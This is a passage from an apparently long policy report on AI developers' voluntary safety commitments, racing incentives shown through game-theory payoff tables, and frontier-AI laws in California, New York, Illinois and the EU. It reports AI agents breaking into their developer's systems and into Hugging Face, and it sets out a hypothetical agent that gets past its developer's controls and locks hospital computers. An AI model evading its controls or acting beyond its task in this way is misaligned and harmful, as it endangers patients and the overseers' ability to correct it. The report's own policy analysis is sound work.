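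The statement is correct that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained in a public post. The statement is more useful as a test of how much reputational damage hurts a company, since that is the only penalty attached to a voluntary commitment. Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed later that month. The criticism might have lowered its share price, but the penalty cannot have been severe.

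Companies do sometimes hold back without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September. These decisions count against the view that developers will always put speed first. But Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes, and both decisions are narrower than the promise Anthropic dropped. The November pause applies to release, while the 2023 commitment also covered development, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage before its release.

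### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest set of promises dates from 29 September 2026, when six companies signed a short document with President Trump. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

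Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four points. The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. The table combines the four points with the deadlines, which are taken from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

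| What the companies promised | What they will do by when |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
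| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the fixes | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. The signers accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. The accord is separate from the June executive order on government access to models before release.

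Much of the accord describes what the companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that leading developers already had the kind of controls described in the first point, but that these do not always work, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The accord therefore reduces risk mainly to the extent that it makes such controls work better, which the other three points are meant to do.

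The board committee could be the most valuable of these. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. An internal team cannot help much if executives overrule it, but it could take its concerns to a committee of independent directors. The committee's value will depend on who sits on it and whether it can delay a project, and the accord leaves both to the companies.

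Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public checking. The accord suits its signers better than its 2023 predecessor did, since it covers a small group of companies that build advanced models or the chips that run them. The December dates also make it somewhat more precise. It does badly on public checking, because the auditor will report to the board and none of the four points requires the company to publish the findings. The task force's meeting with the signers is at least a start on monitoring, which the 2023 commitments lacked.

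In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the computer scientist Robin Jia doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues in the same article that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. None of the accord's deadlines has passed, so nobody can say whether the companies will keep their promises. An easy first check will be possible after 31 December, when reporters can ask each company to name its auditor.

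### A test from the chemical industry

Voluntary programmes in older industries have had time to show results. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Four years later the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public that its members agreed to follow. Like the AI commitments, the programme began without explicit penalties for members that did not follow the codes.

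King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the annual reports of toxic chemical releases that American law required plants to submit to the government, so they did not have to rely on what companies chose to publish. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They tracked members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme began.

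The study found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that without penalties, a company with a poor record can join to improve its reputation and change little. The study was not an experiment, and the firms that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture, so it does not prove that membership slowed their improvement. But it is strong evidence against the claim that the programme made members improve faster.

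Voluntary commitments may work better in AI than in the chemical industry. The frontier developers are few and closely watched, and the best-known companies scored highest on the White House commitments, whereas heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care. But King and Lenox could test Responsible Care's effect only because every plant had to report the same figures by law, whether or not its owner had joined. AI has no equivalent measure. Researchers studying whether the 2026 accord made models safer will have to rely largely on what the signers choose to disclose, as Wang and colleagues did.

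### Promises as a trial run for law

The best defence of voluntary commitments is that they test a rule before it becomes law. Wildeford argues that good rules for a new technology are hard to write, because legislators must anticipate harms that nobody yet understands well. Mistakes can also last, and he cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would help the environment. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works and what it costs. Airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for government rules.

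Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, a developer that skips the tests may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, even if it never promised to run them.

Safety frameworks show that voluntary practice can lead to law in AI. METR proposed them, companies adopted them, and GovAI traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to them. Legislatures could require something that several developers had already shown they could do.

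Wildeford acknowledges two weaknesses in this defence. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, while AI can go from guessing at random to beating people at a task in two or three years. Learning from failure also requires a failure that people survive. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but losing control of a very capable AI system might leave no chance to pass a law afterwards. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good place to start and that stronger measures will soon be necessary.

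A voluntary trial also tests only the measures companies are willing to try. Governments have learned a good deal from voluntary practice about safety frameworks, testing and reporting, but little about compulsory pauses, since Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before the public could see how one would work in practice. The defence is therefore weakest for the rules that would burden companies most, which are also the most relevant to AGI-level risks. It also depends on regulation eventually following the trial. The 2023 commitments were supposed to bridge the gap until regulation arrived, but three years later the White House obtained another set of voluntary commitments.

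In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design, but also as the one in operation for the most capable systems. Rost borrows a three-part test of accountability: outsiders can see what a company does, some body can make the company justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Voluntary commitments have so far met the first part unevenly and the other two hardly at all.

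Companies tend to keep promises that name a specific act and a date, that outsiders can easily check, and that do little harm to the business or help it. The Seoul frameworks met most of these conditions. Anthropic's pause commitment was specific, but keeping it could have made the company lose its place in the market, and no competitor had committed to pause too.

Wildeford adds that companies take their promises more seriously when they expect backsliding to bring public anger and government action. That expectation is now weak in Washington. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the accord, Trump promised that the federal government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

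## Why would binding rules change what grants and promises do not?

The main argument for binding rules is that a legal penalty can change a developer's incentives to hurry, while grants and promises leave them in place. This argument rests on three claims: a developer keeps most of the gain from an early release but bears little of the harm, a developer that delays loses ground to rivals, and safety research alone changes neither of these facts. All three claims are broadly right, but they have exceptions that help show when a grant would be enough.

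### Who gains from speed

A developer can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay, so it collects much of the value of a new model. Bystanders harmed by the model have to sue for compensation. Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that most victims never sue, and that most lawsuits that are filed end in dismissal or a small settlement. Developers bear an even smaller share of very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a developer, a worse one costs its shareholders nothing extra.

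This claim is weaker for AI than for ordinary pollution. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), many of the most severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents intruded into OpenAI's own systems. But they also broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, and an engineered pandemic could reach everyone.

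Even developers that would lose everything in a catastrophe have too little reason to avoid one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each counts only its own share, a third, of the danger that its speed adds. The model leaves out losses to everyone else, and including them would make that fraction much smaller.

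A developer that pauses loses ground to rivals that keep going, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among pairs of participants who raced each other and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often than those in front, and once both players had chosen it, they tended to keep doing so. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, had seen such behaviour in the car and chemical industries and expected more of it in AI, where the winner may take everything.

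The pressure has limits, though, since both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2026 without any law requiring it.

Safety research can make careful work cheaper, but it does not make an early lead less valuable or make developers bear more of the harm they cause. Whether it is enough therefore depends on how much developers are tempted to hurry because care is expensive and how much because they want the lead.

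### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The table shows what one of them earns after subtracting the cost of careful work, which is 10. The numbers are invented and don't include harm to the public.

| This developer is | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 |
| Fast | 75 | 35 |

A developer earns more by going fast whatever its rival does. It earns 75 instead of 40 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 10 if the rival is fast. Both developers therefore go fast and earn 35 each, although they would earn 40 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful does not solve it, because each developer can gain 35 by breaking the promise. A developer would keep the promise only if breaking it did more than 35 worth of damage to its reputation.

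Now suppose that a funder pays the full 10 that careful work costs or, equivalently, that researchers make careful work free. A careful developer now earns 50 against a careful rival and 20 against a fast one, while a fast developer still earns 75 and 35. A developer therefore still earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does, because most of the incentive to go fast came from the lead rather than from the cost of care.

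A penalty reduces a fast developer's expected earnings by its size times the probability that it is imposed. This expected penalty must exceed 35, the most a developer can gain by going fast, to make careful work the better choice in every case. With the grant, it only needs to exceed 25.

| Policy | Gain from going fast if the rival is careful | Gain from going fast if the rival is fast | Result |
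|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 25 | Both fast |
| Grant of 10 | 25 | 15 | Both fast |
| Expected penalty of 30 | 5 | −5 | One careful, one fast |
| Expected penalty of 36 | −1 | −11 | Both careful |
| Grant of 10 and expected penalty of 26 | −1 | −11 | Both careful |

The middle row shows a danger of moderate penalties. With a penalty of 30, one developer pays it as a business expense and still earns 45, while its careful rival earns 10.

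If a regulator penalises only one fast developer in ten, the fine has to exceed 350 to deter them, which is more than four times the most that going fast can earn. A law with small fines or few inspectors may therefore change nothing. Grants that pay for careful work lower the necessary fine to 250. If grants instead pay for testers and investigators, and this raises the chance of a penalty to one in two, the necessary fine falls to 70. In this example, grants do more good by helping to catch careless developers than by subsidising careful ones.

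Rewarding careful developers with more than 35 each would also work, but the funder would have to keep paying, whereas a penalty that deters developers never has to be collected. Tsoy finds a similar trade-off. Audits and fines raise safety spending without public money but cut profits and may slow AI adoption, while subsidies raise both safety spending and profits at public expense.

In the example, the penalty leaves the developers better off, at 40 each instead of 35. This may help explain why some AI developers ask for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US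 government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. Critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. The example is compatible with both views, because a penalty that ends the race between developers benefits them whether or not it benefits anyone else.

A grant can be enough when an early lead is worth less. Suppose a fast developer earns only 45 against a careful rival, who earns 28. Without help both still go fast, because doing so gains 5 against a careful rival and 7 against a fast one. With a grant of 10, a careful developer earns 50 against a careful rival, compared with 45 for going fast, and 38 against a fast rival, compared with 35. Both then choose care without any penalty for going fast. In general, a grant that covers the cost of care succeeds only if the gain from going fast is smaller than that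 cost. Better monitoring of a company's own agents may meet this condition, but holding back a profitable model for six months almost certainly does not.

The penalty must also apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that developer earns 10 and its rival earns 75, which is why people worry about competitors in China.

### When rivals restrain themselves

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because the developers choose only once. Real companies release models every few months and watch one another. If the two developers repeat the game, and each will go fast forever once the other does, then the first to go fast gains 35 in that round and loses 5 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice for a developer that values each round at 87.5% or more of the round before. If its rival needs two rounds to notice that it has gone fast, that threshold rises to about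 94%.

Patient companies that can see what their rivals are doing might hold back without a law, but a company that expects the next breakthrough to decide the race permanently would have little reason to do so.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge, and unconditional racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist. In that case, both firms may prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

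The model gives the best theoretical reason to think that safety research can change firms' incentives. One version assumes a constant danger whenever technology is ahead of safety. With the paper's illustrative values for how progress affects profits, if safety advances at half the firms' top speed, restraint becomes possible at a hazard rate of 0.5 and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, those thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms give up less growth by waiting when safety moves quickly, so they will wait at a lower level of danger. Funders who speed up safety research could therefore make voluntary restraint more likely, but they could not guarantee it. If the danger instead grows steadily as technology gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as technology.

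The firms in this model also consider only their own lost profits. A danger too small to make them slow down could still be unacceptable to the public, and in that case only an outside rule would help.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their unreleased models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. A duty to disclose the abilities of internal models could therefore support restraint, even without a large fine for moving fast.

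Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins, and disaster follows with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety. If teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, and safety is below its maximum, each chooses

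safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, μ is the range over which their abilities vary, and e measures how much they mind losing to each other. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the danger disappears. Once each of two fully hostile teams knows its own ability, however, the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

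Information has different effects in the two models because firms can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and the first AI ends the race, so learning that a rival is close only encourages a team to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and the threat of a response deters cheating. Today's gradual releases look more like the second model, though a sudden breakthrough would look more like the first.

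Armstrong and colleagues do not model fines. They recommend mergers, more trust between teams, and research into kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage. A funder could support that research, which would reduce the benefit of cutting corners rather than just making care less expensive. This may be hard now that the main developers have invested so heavily in one approach.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on work by Tan, presents a more pessimistic model. In this model, the leader and the follower bear the same expected loss from misaligned AI, so that loss doesn't affect a firm's decision about whether to jump ahead of its rival. Firms can therefore race even when the race has a negative expected value for them. The paper proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the race's surplus to fund faster safety learning.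 This would avoid coercion, but firms would have to join before they felt sure of winning.

### Rewards, sanctions and enforceable promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewarding care with punishing carelessness. In its model, teams race in pairs for a large prize. Careless teams advance s times as fast as careful ones, but a careless winner loses everything with probability p. If every team is careless, progress is s times as fast and a fraction p of the winnings disappears, so the teams are better off as a group if they are all careful when p is above 1 − 1/s. But teams copy whoever is doing well, which spreads carelessness unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

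If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, care is better for the group once the risk exceeds 33%, but it spreads by itself only above 78%. Between these figures, the teams face a dilemma like the one in the two-developer example. The cost of careful work appears in neither formula because the prize is so much larger, so a grant that only covered this cost would change nothing here either.

Careful teams in the model can give up some of their own speed to slow a careless competitor (a sanction) or help a careful one (a reward). In the dilemma range, sanctions usually work better. When the risk is below 33%, strong sanctions prevent risk-taking that would have benefited the teams, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be the stronger tool when the risk is clearly high.

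That conclusion depends on who bears the losses. In the model, a disaster harms only the careless team, which loses its winnings. If a disaster could also kill people with no stake in the race, care would be worthwhile at much lower probabilities of disaster, and some of what the model treats as over-regulation would be sensible. The model's rewards and sanctions are also changes to a team's speed made by its competitors, so they only loosely resemble grants and fines.

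Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a policy that works when the risk is unknown. Two teams may agree beforehand to be careful. If both sign and one cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down, but a team that refuses to sign can take risks freely. At low risk, teams stay out of agreements, so the policy does not suppress useful risk-taking. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful teams sign, punish cheats, and go fast against teams that refuse to sign, so refusing gives a team no chance to exploit a careful rival. At higher risks, most teams are careful without an agreement.

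This result gives little support to promises like the White House accord, because companies in the model are free to join but face sanctions if they cheat, so their commitments work more like contracts. When the sanctions are inefficient, some companies sign and cheat anyway.

Michael Dickens, in a review of AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests a law that would make a company's published safety policy binding. Such a law could have stopped Anthropic from deleting its promise to pause. It might also have discouraged Anthropic from making the promise, unless the law set a minimum for what a policy must contain.

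A binding rule is also not enough if it leaves the race unchanged. Gan's three developers divide their computing among improving their models, safety research and serving customers. The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: each developer spends 50% of its computing on improving models | 75% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety research instead of 5%, with no limit on speed | 54% |
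| One developer cuts its spending on improving models to 0.06% | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay the result by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule that cuts all three developers to 0.06% | 6% |

When one developer slows down alone, it achieves 27% of the improvement that the same rule would bring if it bound all three developers. When all of them do more safety research, they use some of the extra safety to go faster. Gan concludes that the White House accord may lower the risk but will not slow the race, and that writing its four points into law would not slow it either. In the model, the race would also end if every developer published its capability findings at once, so that nobody could get ahead, but in practice this would hand the findings to foreign competitors.

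The size of these effects depends largely on the model's inputs. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on improving models, and sets the strength of competition to produce that result. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but below about 12% the model cannot produce the assumed race at any strength of competition. The best-supported result is the comparison between one developer slowing down and all of them doing so. The model also offers little support for mild rules, because its safest option takes 69 months instead of 18 and is close to a halt.

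### Researchers or advocates

Binding rules can help only if someone gets them passed. Green-Lowe estimated in 2025 that AI governance in the United States had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that it needed the reverse. He thought people already understood the developers' bad incentives well enough, but that the political effort to change them was missing. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon, though many of them work mainly on other subjects.

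The estimate comes from LinkedIn data, as Dickens notes, so it depends on how people describe their jobs, but he agrees with its direction. According to his review's summary, funding for turning safety ideas into law and practice is less than a tenth of funding for research. He says that building a field of policy research and waiting for a consensus could take 10 to 20 years, by which time it may be too late to act.

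This makes a good case for more advocates, but neither figure shows that three advocates per researcher is the right ratio. Research has also led to law, as METR's proposal for safety frameworks did, and advocates need ideas like this to promote.

Green-Lowe criticizes only governance research, so a funder could accept his argument without cutting alignment research. He expects companies to adopt most good ideas from technical safety research soon after someone invents them. The two-developer example suggests that he is too optimistic, at least about methods that would make a company lose its lead.

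### Whether to act now

The most serious reason to delay regulation is that good rules need knowledge nobody has yet. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in use, and that by then it is hard to control. Green-Lowe replies that nobody needs to know the exact danger to see that some regulation is needed. He wants companies to consult at least one other party before they deploy a billion-dollar model. This could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, or an internal researcher with legal whistleblower protection.

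The Hugging Face break-in, which no public agency was equipped to investigate, supports his argument, at least for modest rules. Lawmakers could require companies to report incidents and keep records without any advance in the science of testing. The objection still holds for rules that would set an acceptable level of risk or speed. In Gan's model, lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% raises the ideal share of computing devoted to better models from 0.06% to 0.72%. A regulator would have no reliable way to choose between these figures.

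Another worry is that early rules will become hard to change, as Wildeford warned, or that lawmakers will pass a weak one and consider the matter closed. Dickens answers that legislatures can amend laws, and that the first environmental protections were weak but grew stronger. In a brief reading of history, he found that weak rules led to stronger ones more often than to fatigue, though there were examples of both. Green-Lowe's group drafted a bill that would create an office solely to keep the technical thresholds up to date. He also argues that a rule that becomes obsolete in a few years may still prevent a disaster before then.

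These replies work better for reporting duties than for detailed safety standards. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt its system, and finds that a legal minimum for safety can do harm if it is too weak.

Waiting has a similar problem, because companies also become harder to regulate, which leaves governments with fewer options than it may seem. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) argues that developers have reason to make themselves indispensable while the public isn't paying attention. They can do so by becoming important to the economy, working with the military, and using AI to speed up their own research until governments cannot keep up. Anthropic's stock market value suggests that the first of these is well under way.

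Advocacy can also backfire by making AI safety one party's cause. Green-Lowe thinks about four hours of training can teach most advocates to avoid partisan language, and that they should insist on sponsors from both parties. He adds that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, so waiting does not avoid a fight. Dickens found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support and infers, without direct evidence, that quieter advocacy is unlikely to do harm. He worries more about advocates who stress how powerful AI will be, because this has encouraged people to build it in the past.

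Training advocates to speak carefully may not be enough, since an idea can become partisan when one party adopts it. The Biden administration put safety measures into an executive order, and Trump repealed it. Green-Lowe himself thinks it was careless to rely on an order that only one party supported. The events of 2026 only partly answer this objection. Trump's administration has sponsored voluntary measures, which shows that a Republican government will accept some safety measures if they are its own and carry no penalties, but binding federal law remains blocked.

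Fox concludes that governments should pay for alignment research while such a blockage lasts. He argues that politicians of every party can support it, that it is cheap, and that if a large effort fails, they will at least learn that the problem is very hard. In March 2025 he estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment. He proposed a Global Alignment Fund and calculated that 11 countries could raise the total almost tenfold by adding 1% of their research and development budgets.

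Private grants for alignment research are growing so fast that it is now harder to argue the field is severely underfunded. Government money is still scarce, so Fox's proposal would diversify the field's funding even if it did not transform it.

Fox also expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, such as a cyberattack or an AI agent trying to copy itself. The Hugging Face break-in came 16 months later. It led to letters from Congress, lawsuits and a voluntary accord, but no federal statute. Fox's advice therefore still makes sense for Washington, but it is a weaker reason to wait in California, New York or Brussels, where legislators have already passed laws.

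## What do existing laws and courts already demand of developers?

Frontier developers already have binding safety duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The four laws mostly require developers to write a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In lawsuits, courts can also order a company to change its practices or pay for harm, even where no AI statute applies.

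### The four laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July with SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it largely tracks the other two laws, but it is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

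The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates many uses of AI. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
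| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of its training data; most safety documents go to the Commission |
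| Testing and audit | Whatever tests the framework promises | Whatever tests the framework promises | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | Compulsory testing, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
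| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Accounts of New York's maximum fine differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, while the governor's office announced a $3 million cap for repeat violations when the governor signed the bill. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. The Illinois figures come from a policy brief by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

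SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do in that case. The framework must also cover the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an AI cyberattack or a model's help with a biological weapon. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

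The framework matters most because a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. This rule is close to the one Dickens proposed, and it was already law in California when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It did not prevent the change because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for ignoring a promise that still stands, but not for withdrawing one.

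The reports on new models are less demanding. In Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a report must include the developer's website, a way for the public to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can put all of this in the "system card" that most of them already publish with a new model. The duty therefore adds little work for leading companies, but it prevents them from dropping the practice when competition gets harder.

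Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes detailed rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and Carahsoft says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The public can read a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report, whereas the auditors promised in the White House accord report to the company's board. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

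But the audit covers only compliance with the framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still have no duty to say whether the tests were any good.

Employees may be a better source of information than auditors because they see problems months before an annual review. California protects staff who report serious dangers, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that they can sue over retaliation. Illinois also requires an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

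### The European Act and its Code

The EU duties go beyond disclosure. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

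A signatory to the Code writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The Code also generally calls for testing by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified tester.

The Act takes effect in stages. The duties of general-purpose developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by then into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or scoring loans, to as late as December 2027. That proposal did not change the duties of frontier developers or the August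 2026 start of enforcement.

### Compute and revenue as triggers

All four laws use training computation to decide which models deserve attention. Engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU threshold but falls just short of the American one. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed both. The New York definition, as set out by the insurance publisher IRMI, counts more than the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving work into later fine-tuning.

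A company can calculate before training starts whether its model will cross a compute threshold. Lawyers would have much more to argue about if the law applied to any "dangerous" model. But compute measures the size of the effort, and a more efficient developer may produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The EU partly corrects for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it.

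The states add a revenue test, which moves their laws partway towards regulating developers as companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The test spares universities and small firms the cost of writing a framework. But a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and only have to provide the basic model report, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. In California it would not even face SB 53's fines, which apply only to large developers.

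### One incident under four laws

Suppose a large developer sells a model in all four jurisdictions. An agent running on the model abandons its task, gets past the developer's controls and locks a hospital group's computers in Chicago and Paris. One patient dies because treatment is delayed, and others are still in danger. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Deadline | Who must hear | Source of the duty |
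|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or a public safety authority | California and Illinois, because lives are at risk |
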